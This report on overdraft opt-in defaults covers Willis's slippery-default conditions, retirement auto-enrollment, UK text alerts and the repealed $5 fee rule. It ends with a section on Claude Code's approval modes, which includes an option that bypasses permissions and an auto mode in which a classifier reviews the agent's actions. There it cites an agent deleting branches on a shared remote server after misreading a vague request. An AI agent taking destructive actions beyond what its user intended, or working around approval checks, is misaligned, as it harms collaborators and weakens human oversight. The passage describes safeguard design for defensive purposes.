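Willis and Sarin disagree more fundamentally about what counts as success. Willis judges the rule by whether people who would otherwise overdraw repeatedly stayed in the protective default. Sarin judges it mainly by whether customers as a whole paid less, but also argues that benefits to poorer customers should count for more.

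Sarin illustrates this with an imaginary bank whose accounts each cost $100 to run. It charges everyone $90 and collects another $20 in overdraft fees from the half of its customers who are inattentive. If a regulator bans the overdraft fee and the bank raises its basic charge to $100, inattentive customers save $10 and attentive ones pay $10 more. The total paid stays the same, but Sarin would call this an improvement because inattentive customers tend to be poorer.

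By that standard, a fall in total revenue does not show that the rule succeeded, because it does not show who saved the money. The results for heavy overdrafters are more relevant, and they are mixed. About 55% did not opt in, and the CFPB's comparison suggests that they saved roughly $347 each in six months. Even if self-selection accounts for part of that saving, it is too large to call the rule a complete failure. The other 45% opted in and paid only $107 less than before, and the rule probably did not cause that fall.

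Neither Willis nor Sarin measured what customers lost when banks declined their payments. Lower fees leave customers better off only if the savings are worth more to them than the purchases they delayed or gave up. Customers clearly gained when banks paid overdrafts without a fee, as they did in many cases, because the payment went through and the customer saved the fee. The value of the declined purchases is unknown because the CFPB's researchers generally could not see those transactions in the banks' records.

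## Why did this default give way when others hold?

At the large banks in the CFPB's *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013), about 84% of accounts had not opted in to overdraft coverage at the end of 2011, so most accounts kept the default. Automatic enrollment in workplace retirement plans, the precedent the Federal Reserve cited, keeps only a somewhat larger share of people in its default. The two defaults differ more in who stays with them. Automatic enrollment has its greatest effect on young and low-paid employees, who seldom join a plan on their own, whereas almost half of heavy overdrafters, the customers with the most fees to avoid, opted in to overdraft coverage.

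### Automatic enrollment in retirement plans

In a typical US workplace retirement plan, employees put part of each paycheck into an investment account, and many employers add a matching contribution. An employee who does nothing stays out of the plan under voluntary enrollment. With automatic enrollment, the employer signs up each new employee at a set rate, such as 3% of pay, and the employee has to act to leave. Willis cites a study in which more than 85% of new hires participated after a switch from voluntary to automatic enrollment, nearly double the earlier rate.

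Recent figures show a similar gap. Vanguard's *How America Saves 2026* (2026), a report by an investment company that administers many of these plans, estimates participation in 2025:

| Eligible employees | Voluntary enrollment | Automatic enrollment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 94% |
| Less than two years in the job | 39% | 90% |
| Under 25 | 24% | 90% |
| Income below $15,000 | 16% | 80% |
| Income of $150,000 or more | 89% | 98% |

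Employers choose which kind of plan to offer, so differences between employers may explain part of the gap. But the gap is far wider for new and low-paid employees than for the best paid, as one would expect if the default mainly affects people who would not have got around to joining.

Willis argues that automatic enrollment succeeds because nobody with access to employees gains much from talking them out of the plan. The companies that run the plans generally earn more when more people join, and employers benefit because participation tends to make employees more productive and less likely to leave.

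Matching contributions complicate this a little, because an employer saves money when an employee leaves the plan. An employer that chose automatic enrollment presumably accepted the cost of matching. But federal law now requires automatic enrollment in most plans set up after December 29, 2022, so some employers may have a default they would not have chosen. Comparing how often their employees leave the plan with how often employees do so where the employer chose the default would be a good test of Willis's explanation.

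Employees may also stay because leaving means giving up the employer's match. *The Impact of Employer Matching on Savings Plan Participation Under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2007) estimates that removing a typical match (50 cents per dollar, on up to 6% of pay) would reduce participation after six months by 5 to 11 percentage points. Most employees would therefore stay without the match.

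The retirement default has been less successful at raising the amount people save. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared employees hired in the year before and the year after nine firms introduced automatic policies. Automatic enrollment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Employees who had to enroll themselves partly caught up over time, and people who changed jobs withdrew 42% of their balances in cash.

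Many plans also raise each employee's contribution every year unless the employee objects. In 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, and 29% accepted the third. Acceptance was 60% or more in a larger set of plans run by Vanguard. Employees also move away from high starting rates. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found that only 25% of employees were still at the 12% default a year after joining the firm, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults.

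People left these defaults without any company campaigning against them. An employee who can't spare 12% of each paycheck will probably notice that the default is too high without any help. But a company that opposes a default can persuade people to leave who would otherwise have stayed, and it can concentrate on those whose departure is most profitable.

### Willis's four conditions

By comparing overdrafts with retirement saving and other cases, Willis identified four conditions that make a policy default slippery:

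1. Someone opposes the default strongly enough to spend money getting people to leave it.
2. That opponent can reach people when they are able to leave.
3. People find the choice confusing.
4. People have no clear preference beforehand.

Retirement saving has most of these features, but it lacks a company that opposes the default. Employers and plan companies can easily reach employees at work and at home. The choice is confusing. In data from 2004, nearly 40% of employees could not correctly say whether their pension promised a set benefit or depended on contributions. Preferences are also uncertain, because many people want to save something but don't know how much.

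Confusion and uncertain preferences make people more likely to keep a default when nobody is selling anything, but easier to influence when a bank employee is describing the choice. Someone who can't work out the options still has to decide somehow, and can either keep the default or take the employee's advice. A person who already knows what they want has little need for either.

Willis suggests that bank employees, who understand overdraft coverage, probably have it on their own accounts only if they want it. An experiment with low-income tax filers also shows the effect of clear preferences. Researchers put part of some filers' refunds into savings by default, but those filers were no more likely to save than others who had to opt in. This is probably because most had already decided how to spend the money.

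So an opponent of the default who has access to the people it covers determines which way they are pushed, while confusion and uncertainty affect how easily they move. A regulator therefore can't judge a default by testing it on confused people in a neutral setting, because the more strongly it holds there, the more vulnerable it may be once a motivated seller explains the choice.

The comparison with retirement plans does not prove that the overdraft default gave way because banks opposed it, since the two defaults also have different consequences. An employee who stays in the plan often receives employer contributions, while a bank customer who keeps the overdraft default may have a card declined. The gap between banks is better evidence. Every bank had the same default, yet heavy overdrafters opted in about four times as often at the two banks with the highest opt-in rates as at the two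 with the lowest.

### When persuasion pays

Willis's first condition depends on money. A bank that wants to maximize profit will try to persuade a customer when:

p × R > c

Here p is the chance that asking succeeds, R is the extra revenue if the customer opts in, and c is the cost of asking. A rough value for R is the CFPB's net difference in fees between customers who opted in and those who did not.

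Suppose that a telephone call costs the bank $5 and succeeds 10% of the time. Both numbers are invented, but they show how the incentive changes with past overdrafts:

| Items, January–June 2010 | R, over six months | p × R, if p is 10% | Lowest p that covers a $5 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | $47 | $4.70 | 10.6% |
| 4–10 | $120 | $12.00 | 4.2% |
| More than 10 | $347 | $34.70 | 1.4% |

On these numbers, the bank would lose 30 cents on each call to a customer in the first group and make almost $30 on each call to a heavy overdrafter. It could fail to persuade 98 of every 100 heavy overdrafters and still make a profit. This is why consultants told banks to telephone the customers who paid the most fees, who were also the ones the default was meant to protect.

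The cost of asking also affects whom banks ask. Asking a new customer who is already in a branch one more question costs almost nothing, so banks have reason to ask everyone. Letters are also cheap, but calls and cash gifts are expensive enough that banks need to choose whom to target. This could explain why most accounts that opted in had no recent overdrafts, even though banks had the strongest motive to pursue heavy overdrafters.

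Several adjustments would change the estimate of the incentive. The chance of success, p, should count only customers who would not have opted in anyway. If 30% of heavy overdrafters would opt in without a call and 40% would after one, p is 10%, not 40%. Self-selection may have inflated the $347. Banks also lose money when customers never repay their overdrafts. But consent lasts until the customer revokes it, so the fees could continue for years.

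These corrections probably don't change the order of the three groups. Even if the true value for heavy overdrafters were about $174, half the estimate, it would still be well above the middle group's full estimate of $120.

A bank may also count lawsuits and bad publicity as costs of asking customers to opt in. If those costs are high enough, asking stops being worthwhile even though the fees are large. This fits Sarin's explanation for Bank of America's retreat.

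### Credit cards, company directors and other cases

The closest comparison is the consent rule for credit cards. Under the Credit CARD Act of 2009, a card company needs a customer's express consent before charging a fee for going over the credit limit. The default is similar to the one for overdrafts, as are the customers' confusion and the company's access to customers. But Willis found that most card companies made little effort to get consent, and many dropped the fee.

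Willis attributes this to restrictions on the fee. A company could charge it only once per billing cycle, and the fee could not exceed the amount the customer was over the limit. In practice, the company could collect at most $35 a month. Someone who went at least $35 over the limit every month would pay no more than $210 in half a year, and most customers would pay far less. By comparison, the average difference among heavy overdrafters was $347, and no federal rule capped the number of overdraft fees. The restrictions reduced R in the inequality until it no longer justified the cost of asking.

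The case is persuasive, but it does not isolate the effect of the limits, because the same reform introduced both the limits and the consent rule. Card companies also earn interest on what customers borrow, so they may have needed this fee less than banks needed overdraft fees.

Company law has a default that gave way under strong opposition. In almost every US state, shareholders can by default collect damages from directors who fail to perform their duties with care. Directors have an obvious reason to dislike this rule and unusually good access to the people who can change it, because directors draft amendments to the company's articles and decide when shareholders vote on them. Of the 100 largest companies on the Fortune list, 99 had adopted a waiver of the rule.

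The near-unanimous result fits Willis's conditions about motive and access, but it is weaker evidence that directors took advantage of confused shareholders. Many shares belong to professional investors, who may accept the waiver because it makes good directors easier to recruit. A single vote also binds every shareholder, whereas a bank has to persuade each customer separately.

Companies that oppose a default but have no role in the opt-out process can sometimes reach people through advertising. When Sweden began requiring citizens to put part of their earnings into a retirement account, the government invested the money in a low-cost default fund unless they picked another. Investment firms had no role in the procedure for leaving the default, so they advertised heavily to the public. The firms with the most expensive funds had the most to gain, and they were very successful at attracting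 people. But the government had also advised citizens to make their own choice, so advertising was not the only pressure against the default.

Timing can also remove a firm's motive to undermine a default. Mortgage lenders in the United States used to offer loans that left property tax and insurance out of the monthly payment to make the loans look cheaper. For certain high-cost mortgages, the law later required lenders to collect these amounts for the first year, after which collection continues by default. Willis predicted that borrowers would stay in this default, because a lender gains nothing from making a loan look cheap a year after the borrower took it out.

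### Uninformed opt-out

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, law professors at Harvard and the University of Chicago, explain slippery defaults differently. They separate the difficulty of leaving a default, such as having to fill in a form, from the difficulty of finding out whether leaving is a good idea. Earlier writers had often combined the two. People tend to stay in a default when it is harder to leave. But if it is too hard to find out whether they should leave, they may guess, and leave if they guess that the alternative is better. They call this "uninformed opt-out". For overdrafts, it means opting in without knowing whether the coverage is worth having.

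They illustrate the idea with a numerical model. Suppose the law makes a protection the default. For 60% of people the protection is worth −10, so they would be better off without it. For the other 40% it is worth +20. Going without it is worth 0 to everyone, and leaving the default takes effort worth 1. People don't know which group they belong to, but they can pay to find out.

The average value of the protection is:

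0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = 2

People who know this average but not their own group will stay, because 2 is better than paying 1 to get 0. Now suppose that they wrongly believe 80% of people are better off without the protection. Its value then appears to be:

0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 20 = −4

Everyone who relies on this belief will leave and end up with −1. They would have received 2 on average if they had stayed, so the mistake leaves each of them 3 worse off on average.

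If people learned which group they belong to, only the 60% who are better off without protection would leave the default. People with the mistaken belief would pay up to 4.2 to find out. If the information costs less than that, 60% leave, and if it costs more, everyone does, so a higher cost of information makes the default more slippery. Greater effort has the opposite effect. If the effort of leaving exceeded 4, even people with the mistaken belief would stay without further information.

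Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar apply this reasoning to overdrafts. They assume that most customers rarely overdraw and would gain a little from coverage, while a minority overdraw often and would lose a lot in fees. A customer who did not know which group they were in, but correctly judged the average effect of coverage, would stay in the protective default. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude from the high opt-in rate among heavy overdrafters that many of them probably overestimated the value of coverage, and that banks' marketing sustained the mistake. They accept that others may have learned from experience that the coverage suited them.

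The model fits heavy overdrafters imperfectly, because they had good reason to know that they overdrew often. They were more likely to be wrong about what they were agreeing to, such as whether the opt-in covered checks. The argument still works if "information" includes the terms of the service, but the numerical example involves a different kind of ignorance.

For overdrafts, Willis's account leads to much the same result as Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's, because both give the bank's marketing a large role. Without that marketing, Willis expects confused people to stay in the default, whereas Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar expect them to act on whatever they happen to believe. Retirement plans provide some support for each view. Very few people leave a plan after their employer enrolls them, as Willis would expect. But Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that around 60% of employees eventually leave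 a default contribution rate of 3%, and they argue that most do so without knowing enough to choose a better one.

Willis lists the effort of saying no as one of many forces that banks used to their advantage, while Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar single it out because repeated requests can lead even people who have guessed correctly that coverage is a bad deal to opt in.

### Why competition may not lower the fee

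If competition had already pushed overdraft fees close to cost, R would have been small and banks would have had little reason to oppose the default. In an ordinary market, a bank could win customers by advertising a lower fee. Economists have proposed a reason this may not happen with "add-ons", extra services that a customer buys only after choosing the main product.

Suppose one bank offers free checking and makes its money from overdraft fees. A rival charges $5 a month for checking but little for overdrafts, and advertises how much the first bank's customers pay in overdraft fees. A customer who sees the advertisement can learn to avoid overdrafts and keep the free account. The rival has paid to educate the customer but gains no business, so both banks do better by saying little about overdraft fees.

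*Unshrouding*, by Alan, Cemalcilar and colleagues, reports a field experiment in Turkey that tested part of this theory. The researchers worked with Yapi Kredi, one of the country's largest banks, which charged 60% annual interest on overdrafts. From September to December 2012, the bank sent randomly assigned text messages to 108,000 customers who could overdraw but had not done so in the previous few months. Some messages offered a 50% discount on overdraft interest, some mentioned that overdrafts were available without giving a price, and others promoted only debit card use or automatic bill payment.

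Customers who received a 50% discount on overdrafts were 1.2 percentage points less likely to overdraw than those whose message mentioned overdrafts without a price, against a baseline of 31%. If customers had already known what overdrafts cost, the discount should have increased their use, or at least not reduced it. Mentioning availability alone increased the likelihood of overdrawing by 0.9 points compared with messages that left overdrafts out.

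These results suggest that customers offered half-price overdrafts used them about as often as customers whose messages never mentioned overdrafts. The bank would have given up half its interest on those loans without attracting more borrowing. Alan and colleagues conclude that people tend to underestimate or forget the cost of overdrafts, and that even a discount reminds them of it.

The discount on its own reduced the likelihood of an overdraft by 0.7 points, too small to distinguish confidently from no effect. The reduction was 1.4 points when the bank added a discount on automatic bill payments, and 1.7 points when it added one on debit card purchases instead. Alan and colleagues had expected the combined offers to have a larger effect, because mentioning the cost of overdrafts alongside the payments that cause them could be a stronger reminder to avoid overdrafts. None of the effects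 lasted long after the messages stopped.

The experiment gives a bank good reason not to advertise overdraft prices to existing customers. It did not directly test whether a bank could attract customers from a rival by offering cheaper overdrafts. It also left out people who had overdrawn recently, so it provides little evidence about heavy overdrafters, who had already seen the charges on their accounts and brought in most of the revenue.

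## What else has been tried to reduce the harm?

Besides the consent rule, attempts to reduce the harm from overdraft fees have targeted how banks obtain consent, what customers know when they are about to overdraw, or how much banks can earn. The evidence is best for informing customers. In the United Kingdom, automatic text alerts from banks cut some overdraft charges by almost a fifth. In the United States, redesigned consent forms never came into use, and Congress overturned a rule that would have limited most large banks' overdraft fees to $5 before it took effect. Several large US banks voluntarily cut or ended their fees from 2021, but overdraft revenue has been rising again since 2025.

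### New consent forms

In August 2017 the CFPB released four prototypes of a one-page form to replace the Federal Reserve's model notice, form A-9. Its director, Richard Cordray, said they were meant to help people understand the consequences of opting in. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the agency had developed the prototypes through consumer interviews and was testing them more widely. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB Proposes New Disclosure Form for Overdraft Fees* (2017) reported that the agency planned to find out whether they worked better than the existing form.

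Form A-9 stayed in place after the CFPB released its prototypes in 2017, and the agency's new overdraft rule in 2024 regulated the price without changing the consent process. Lawyers had disagreed about whether the prototypes meant a new rule was coming. Orrick's *CFPB Releases Four Prototype Overdraft Disclosure Forms* (2017), a law firm's note to clients, called the release the first sign of movement toward one. Consumer Finance Monitor doubted that a rule was imminent, because the CFPB had listed the same research and testing in its agendas since 2015.

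A clearer form might have helped some customers, since far fewer opted in during TCF's tests when they had the required notice in front of them as they decided. But a clearer form does little for customers who don't read it before choosing, and the cases against TCF and TD Bank suggest that the bank largely controls whether they read it.

### Stronger rules on consent

Willis considered stronger changes to the consent process, including making customers spend time in the default before they could opt in. Someone who had gone without coverage, and perhaps had a purchase declined, would know better what it was worth. A waiting period would also stop banks from getting consent when customers opened an account, a time when they were more likely to agree. But the Federal Reserve had already rejected even a five-business-day wait.

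Another option was to limit how banks framed the choice. For example, a regulator could ban banks from telling new customers that they could "keep" coverage they had never had. But a bank could switch to a different phrase, and the US Constitution protects truthful advertising. Willis doubted that regulators could overcome these constitutional and institutional constraints.

Customers could also give their decision to an intermediary with no stake in the answer, rather than to the bank. This would limit the bank's access to customers, and Willis lists such access as one of the conditions that make a default slippery. But the bank could still advertise, as Swedish investment firms did to draw people out of the country's default pension fund.

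The main objection to all these measures is that strong versions restrict choice, which a default is supposed to preserve. A long wait amounts to a temporary ban, even for a customer who understands the fee and wants coverage for an emergency. Banks can work around weak versions. Willis concluded that protective defaults were unlikely to succeed against motivated firms without "substantive regulation", meaning rules on the product itself, such as the cap on credit cards' over-limit fees.

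Willis has also suggested requiring firms to make sure that customers understand what they are buying, which would fill the gap that the TCF ruling later exposed in Regulation E. In a 2013 blog post, Willis conceded that the idea was "completely untested" as a way to protect buyers of financial products.

### Text alerts in the United Kingdom

British regulators focused on what customers knew about their accounts. In the UK, an arranged overdraft is a credit line with an agreed limit. An unarranged overdraft occurs when the bank allows a payment that takes the account past that limit, or below zero if no limit was agreed. If the bank refuses the payment, it may charge for an "unpaid item", much like an NSF fee. *Sending out an SMS* (Grubb, Nieboer and colleagues, 2025) reports that customers paid an estimated £2.6 billion in these charges in 2017, and that 5% of customers paid more than half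 of it.

After a regulator's report in 2008, banks agreed to send customers an annual summary of their charges. The summaries had no effect, probably because a yearly total doesn't help on the day an account runs short. From 2012, banks also had to offer text alerts to customers who asked for them. *Time to act* (Adams, Grubb and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 3–8% had signed up for any kind of alert by early 2015.

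The low figure contrasts with the around 16% of accounts at large US banks that had opted in to overdraft coverage. Both choices required the customer to act, but US banks mailed prepaid reply cards and telephoned people, while one of the British researchers found that two major banks offered the alerts only through a hard-to-find online setting. Banks earned money when customers accepted overdraft fees and lost it when alerts helped them avoid charges, and they could keep the number of alerts low by not promoting them.

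The UK competition authority therefore ordered banks to enroll customers automatically, by February 2018, in alerts about unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the banks' conduct, tested these alerts and several others in the months around that date. Its researchers worked with two of the six largest banks and randomly assigned 1.1 million customers to receive particular alerts or to serve as a comparison group.

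In the trial of the compulsory alerts, one bank enrolled some customers in November 2017 and left others without alerts until the end of January. A typical message told the customer that they were using an unarranged overdraft and could avoid charges by transferring money before a cut-off time. Adams and colleagues report the results for two groups:

- **Customers without an arranged overdraft** (34,989 enrolled, 156,618 for comparison) paid 18% less in charges, a saving of 46 pence a month.
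- **Customers with an arranged overdraft** (33,605 enrolled, 201,356 for comparison) saved 39 pence a month. This was only 3.7% of their total charges, because they also paid for arranged borrowing, which these alerts did not measurably reduce.

The savings look small because they are averages over everyone in the trial, including people who paid no charges. In their later analysis, Grubb and colleagues estimated that just-in-time alerts reduced unarranged overdraft and unpaid item charges by 17–19%, and that similar alerts about arranged overdrafts reduced charges for those overdrafts by 4–8%. Across the country, these reductions would save customers £170–240 million a year, or about 7–9% of the £2.6 billion.

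Because customers were randomly assigned, this evidence is stronger than the US comparisons of customers who opted in with those who did not. The experiment also corrected an earlier FCA estimate of 21–25%, which was based on the staggered introduction of alerts at two banks. But it lasted only five months and could not show whether banks would raise other prices to recover the lost income.

Fewer than 10% of the customers automatically enrolled in the alerts opted out, even at the bank where they could do it by replying "NO" to a text. An email inviting customers to sign up raised enrollment by less than nine percentage points. In a telephone survey of about 4,000 participants, 84–92% of those who had stayed enrolled found the alerts helpful and 3–8% disliked them, though 20–28% would rather have signed up themselves.

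No one campaigned against this default, so the experiment does not show that it would have withstood a campaign. But banks had little reason to run one, because persuading an average customer to turn off the alerts would earn the bank only about £5.50 a year (46 pence a month), hardly enough to pay for a phone call. The gain would be larger for customers who overdrew often.

### How the alerts worked, and where they stopped working

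The alerts worked mainly by getting people to move money they already had. Every ten alerts led to about five extra logins, and about a quarter of alerts led to a transfer, averaging £465. Spending fell by only about £4 per alert. Transfers helped because an existing grace period let customers avoid the charge by restoring their balance before the end of the day. Without it, the alerts would have come too late to prevent the charge.

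The alerts also helped customers with low incomes, who might have no savings to transfer, and saved more money for those who overdrew often, kept low balances or seldom checked their accounts. Many had apparently lost track of their balance, and some could borrow from family or friends.

The researchers also tested earlier alerts, sent when a balance fell below £50 or £100, to give customers time to cut their spending. These produced no statistically clear saving beyond that from just-in-time alerts. One difficulty was false alarms, since in older data from two banks, accounts without an arranged overdraft that fell below £100 became overdrawn only 12–14% of the time. Lowering the threshold to £50 barely improved this, and it cut the average time to act from about two days to less than a day and a half.

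Even just-in-time alerts eliminated less than half of avoidable overdrafts. The FCA had estimated that customers could have avoided more than half of their days in overdraft by using savings or a cheaper credit card, but the alerts reduced days in an arranged overdraft by 4–9% and days in an unarranged one by 15–21%.

Sarin treats alerting customers to hidden prices, such as overdraft fees, as an alternative to regulating prices directly. On this view, the market fails because many people don't know about these prices or ignore them, and so pay more than they expect. If so, an alert can correct the mistake and, unlike a ban, leave the service available to those who want it. Sarin accepts that price regulation can also solve the problem.

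The British results support the case for alerts, and a US survey suggests that they could help in the US too. In 2022–2023, the CFPB asked people in households that had paid an overdraft fee about the most recent one. According to *The $12 Billion Overdraft Trap*, a report by Saunders and Sanchez-Adams (2026) for the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the fee had surprised 43% of them, 35% had thought it possible, and 22% had expected it. An alert can help a lot when the fee would have been a surprise and the person has money to move, but it can do little for someone who expected the fee and had no other way to pay.

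In 2019 the FCA extended automatic enrollment in alerts to arranged overdrafts and to more banks. From 2020 it also required banks to replace their mix of daily, monthly and per-transaction charges with a simple interest rate. Unarranged overdrafts had sometimes cost more than 10% a day. By 2023 the six largest banks all offered overdrafts at less than 40% a year. At 40%, borrowing £100 for a week costs about 65 pence.

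Grubb and colleagues attribute the lower rates to competition, because customers could now compare an overdraft with a credit card. The reform also abolished the flat fee, which had made small, short loans expensive, but did not cap the rate. Because it changed both what customers knew and how banks could earn money, it is unclear from the fall in rates alone how much each change contributed.

Alerts also depend on continued regulation. In May 2025, Santander UK stopped sending five kinds of text alert that the rules did not require, including its low-balance warning.

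### The $5 rule and its repeal

The CFPB's rule of December 2024 went directly to the banks' revenue. It covered banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets and was due to take effect on October 1, 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Leaning In*, a law firm's summary, explains the choices it would have given them:

1. Charge no more than $5 for an overdraft.
2. Charge a higher "breakeven" fee that covered only the institution's own documented costs and losses from overdrafts.
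3. Charge more than either amount, but treat the overdraft as a loan under the Truth in Lending Act.

An institution that chose the loan option would have had to open a separate credit account, disclose an annual percentage rate and send regular statements. It would also have had to let customers repay manually, rather than just taking repayment out of their next deposit. Regulators had long exempted overdraft coverage from these requirements because it began as an occasional courtesy.

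The CFPB expected the rule to save customers up to $5 billion a year, or an average of $225 for each household that paid overdraft fees. It would also have removed most of a bank's reason to telephone frequent overdrafters and press them to opt in, whatever the consent rule allowed it to say. Low and colleagues found that frequent overdrafters who had opted in paid 13 extra fees a year. At $5 each, those fees would have brought the bank $65 per customer instead of $442, and little of the $65 would have been profit because the CFPB had set the $5 to cover costs.

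Banks and their trade associations sued in federal court in Mississippi on the day the CFPB issued the rule. They argued that a discretionary overdraft was not "credit" under the Truth in Lending Act and that the act gave the agency no power to limit the fee. They also argued that the rule would reduce short-term funding for customers who depended on it.

The court never decided these questions. Congress overturned the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent regulations, and President Trump signed the resolution on May 9, 2025. The repeal bars the CFPB from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a later law authorizes it. Three days after the signing, the agency withdrew its circular on proof of consent. It also canceled an order that required Navy Federal Credit Union to pay $95 million for charging overdraft fees on purchases that customers had enough money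 to cover when they made them.

### Would a cap have reduced access to credit?

The CFPB's fee calculations show how the banks' warning could have come true. The CFPB first proposed a $3 fee, based on the average loss from unpaid overdrafts at five very large institutions plus $1 for other costs, implying an average loss of about $2 per overdraft. The final rule raised the allowance for other costs to $3, bringing the fee to $5.

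On these figures, a bank charging $5 would lose money on any customer whose expected loss was more than $2 per overdraft, which on a $50 advance means a 4% chance that the customer never repays. With a $35 fee, the bank could accept an expected loss of $32, or a 64% chance of never being repaid. So even if $5 covered the average cost, banks would have had a reason to decline payments for riskier-than-average customers. Banks could still have charged those customers more under the lending rules, but some banks might have decided that the extra work wasn't worthwhile.

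British regulators avoided strict caps partly because they shared this concern. The rule never took effect, so there is no direct evidence of how US banks would have responded.

The industry's earlier warnings have a mixed record. When the Federal Reserve was preparing the consent rule, an executive at Bridge Community Bank predicted that the bank would close 10–15% of its consumer accounts. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the credit card reform would lead the bank to stop offering cards to 15% of its customers. Sarin found that both reforms benefited consumers overall, and advises regulators to give banks' actions more weight than their predictions. But banks also predicted that customers would pay for the Durbin Amendment's cap on card-processing fees, and Sarin's data show that they did, through higher account fees.

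Those results are mostly about prices and consumer welfare, so they do not show whether a bank would refuse its riskiest customers. More useful evidence might come from Bank of America, which cut its overdraft fee from $35 to $10 in 2022. If it then began declining many more payments from customers with weak finances, the industry's argument would be stronger.

The consequences would also depend on those customers' alternatives. According to Saunders and Sanchez-Adams, the CFPB's analysis suggests that most people who pay overdraft or NSF fees have some credit available on a card, usually at a much lower cost. Frequent overdrafters are much more likely to have none, so the group that a cap would have saved the most money also had the most to lose if banks withdrew coverage.

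### Voluntary cuts since 2021

Many large banks had reduced their fees by the time the CFPB issued its rule. The table combines figures from the National Consumer Law Center's *Overdraft Fees Rising In Absence of CFPB Rule* (2026), the Center's earlier list for 2024, and the Reuters report *US bank overdraft fees jump 9% to four-year high, data shows* (Gandel and Gillison, 2026).

| Bank | Policy | Annual overdraft revenue |
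|---|---|---|
| Citibank | Ended overdraft fees in 2022 | $1 million (2024) |
| Capital One | Charges no overdraft fees | $0.2 million (2024) |
| Bank of America | Cut the fee from $35 to $10 in 2022 | $148 million (2024) |
| BMO | Cut the fee from $36 to $15, then raised it to $20 in 2026 | $2 million (2025) |
| Wells Fargo | Added grace periods and other limits | $924 million (2025) |
| JPMorgan Chase | Added grace periods and other limits | $1.1 billion (2025) |

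Ally and American Express do not charge overdraft fees, and none of the 20 largest consumer banks still charges NSF fees. A JPMorgan spokesperson said that 75% of its customers' overdraft transactions carry no fee. Grace periods have reduced overdraft fees, but JPMorgan and Wells Fargo each still collect about a billion dollars a year in such fees.

EMARKETER's *The overdraft fee fight died with a whimper* links the cuts to competition from neobanks, online companies that offered accounts with low or no fees. The National Consumer Law Center attributes them to regulatory pressure, and Bank of America's cut did follow a critical CFPB report. Banks faced both pressures from 2021, so timing alone can't show how much each contributed.

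BMO's reversal fits the regulatory explanation. In 2026, after regulatory pressure had eased, it raised its overdraft fee and cut the amount customers could overdraw without a fee from $50 to $20. But USAA, a bank for military families, introduced overdraft fees in late 2023, when the CFPB was still pressing banks to reduce them.

### Overdraft revenue in 2025 and 2026

US banks' overdraft revenue fell to a record low in the first quarter of 2025 and has risen since. In the third quarter of 2026 they collected $1.6 billion, 9.4% more than in the previous quarter and the most in four years, though far below the all-time high. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo collected $590 million of that, roughly as much as the rest of the 20 largest banks combined. Bank of America's overdraft revenue had risen by 49% since early 2025, but only to $55 million for the quarter.

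The National Consumer Law Center puts overdraft and NSF fees at $12.4 billion for 2025. That estimate includes credit unions, so it is not comparable with the Reuters total. It is also less certain, because the center assumed that fees across the industry grew 2.3%, as they did at the 20 largest banks. Credit unions' figures will be harder to check because their federal regulator stopped requiring the larger ones in 2025 to report this income.

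The price of a single overdraft has changed less than the best-known banks' policies might suggest. Saunders and Sanchez-Adams give an average fee of $27 and a maximum of $35. The average was just over $26 in 2007, so the fee has fallen after inflation. Banks still differ widely in how much they earn from overdrafts per account. Among the 20 largest in 2025, Regions earned the most, at $30 per account a year. Woodforest, a smaller bank, earned $94.

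The recent rise in revenue may reflect customers overdrawing more because they are short of money, rather than banks returning to hard selling. Inflation-adjusted wages had been falling since April 2026, and Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, wondered whether overdrafts were an early sign of credit problems. But Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America thought the increase could not be separated from the weakening of the CFPB. Revenue depends on the number of overdrafts, the share that carry a fee and the size of the fee, so the totals cannot be used to work out how many customers have opted in.

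As federal rules are rolled back, the National Consumer Law Center is asking states to limit overdraft fees to $5 each and to six a year or $200 in total. Its weaker alternative is a ban on overdraft fees for debit card and ATM transactions, which would make the opt-in choice unnecessary. States have clear authority over the banks and credit unions they charter, but their power over national banks, which include the largest collectors of these fees, is limited and legally uncertain.

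Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and plan to scrutinize the CFPB's oversight and enforcement. J.V. Proesel, president of Moebs Services, told Reuters that most banks did not want to introduce fees they would later have to reverse. Proesel said the firm was warning clients to expect regulators or lawmakers to return to overdrafts, "whether it is 2028 or beyond".

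## How have users of AI agents moved from approving each action to auto-approval?

The overdraft rule requires a bank to get a customer's consent once, before it charges the first fee. An AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as a computer's command line, may need its user's consent dozens of times a day, once for each risky action. By early 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had stopped approving actions one by one. In August, Anthropic made automated approval the default for individual and team customers, and in September it extended that default to almost all other interactive users.

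### Approval prompts and what replaces them

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to clean up a project's old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent first lists the branches, which normally needs no approval because it changes nothing. It then prepares a command to delete every branch whose name fits a pattern, including branches on a server that colleagues share. In manual mode, Claude Code stops and shows the programmer the command for approval. The programmer can allow it, refuse it, or allow it and turn off future prompts for similar commands.

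Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real incident of this kind, in which an agent misinterpreted a vague instruction and deleted branches on a remote server. The programmer may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

In bypass mode, the command would run immediately. Users can turn this mode on by starting Claude Code with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. The first time, a warning prompts the user to accept responsibility for what the agent does. A few safeguards remain, such as a prompt before a command that would erase the user's home directory, but users can turn that prompt off too. Anthropic's documentation recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, where the agent cannot damage the user's computer.

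In automated-review mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether the command may run. In Anthropic's version, "auto mode", the agent can read files and edit most of the project's files without review, but most other actions go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision.

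Anthropic designed the classifier to block a deletion like the one in the example, because the request was vague and the action was destructive. The agent would then look for a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, approval prompts return.

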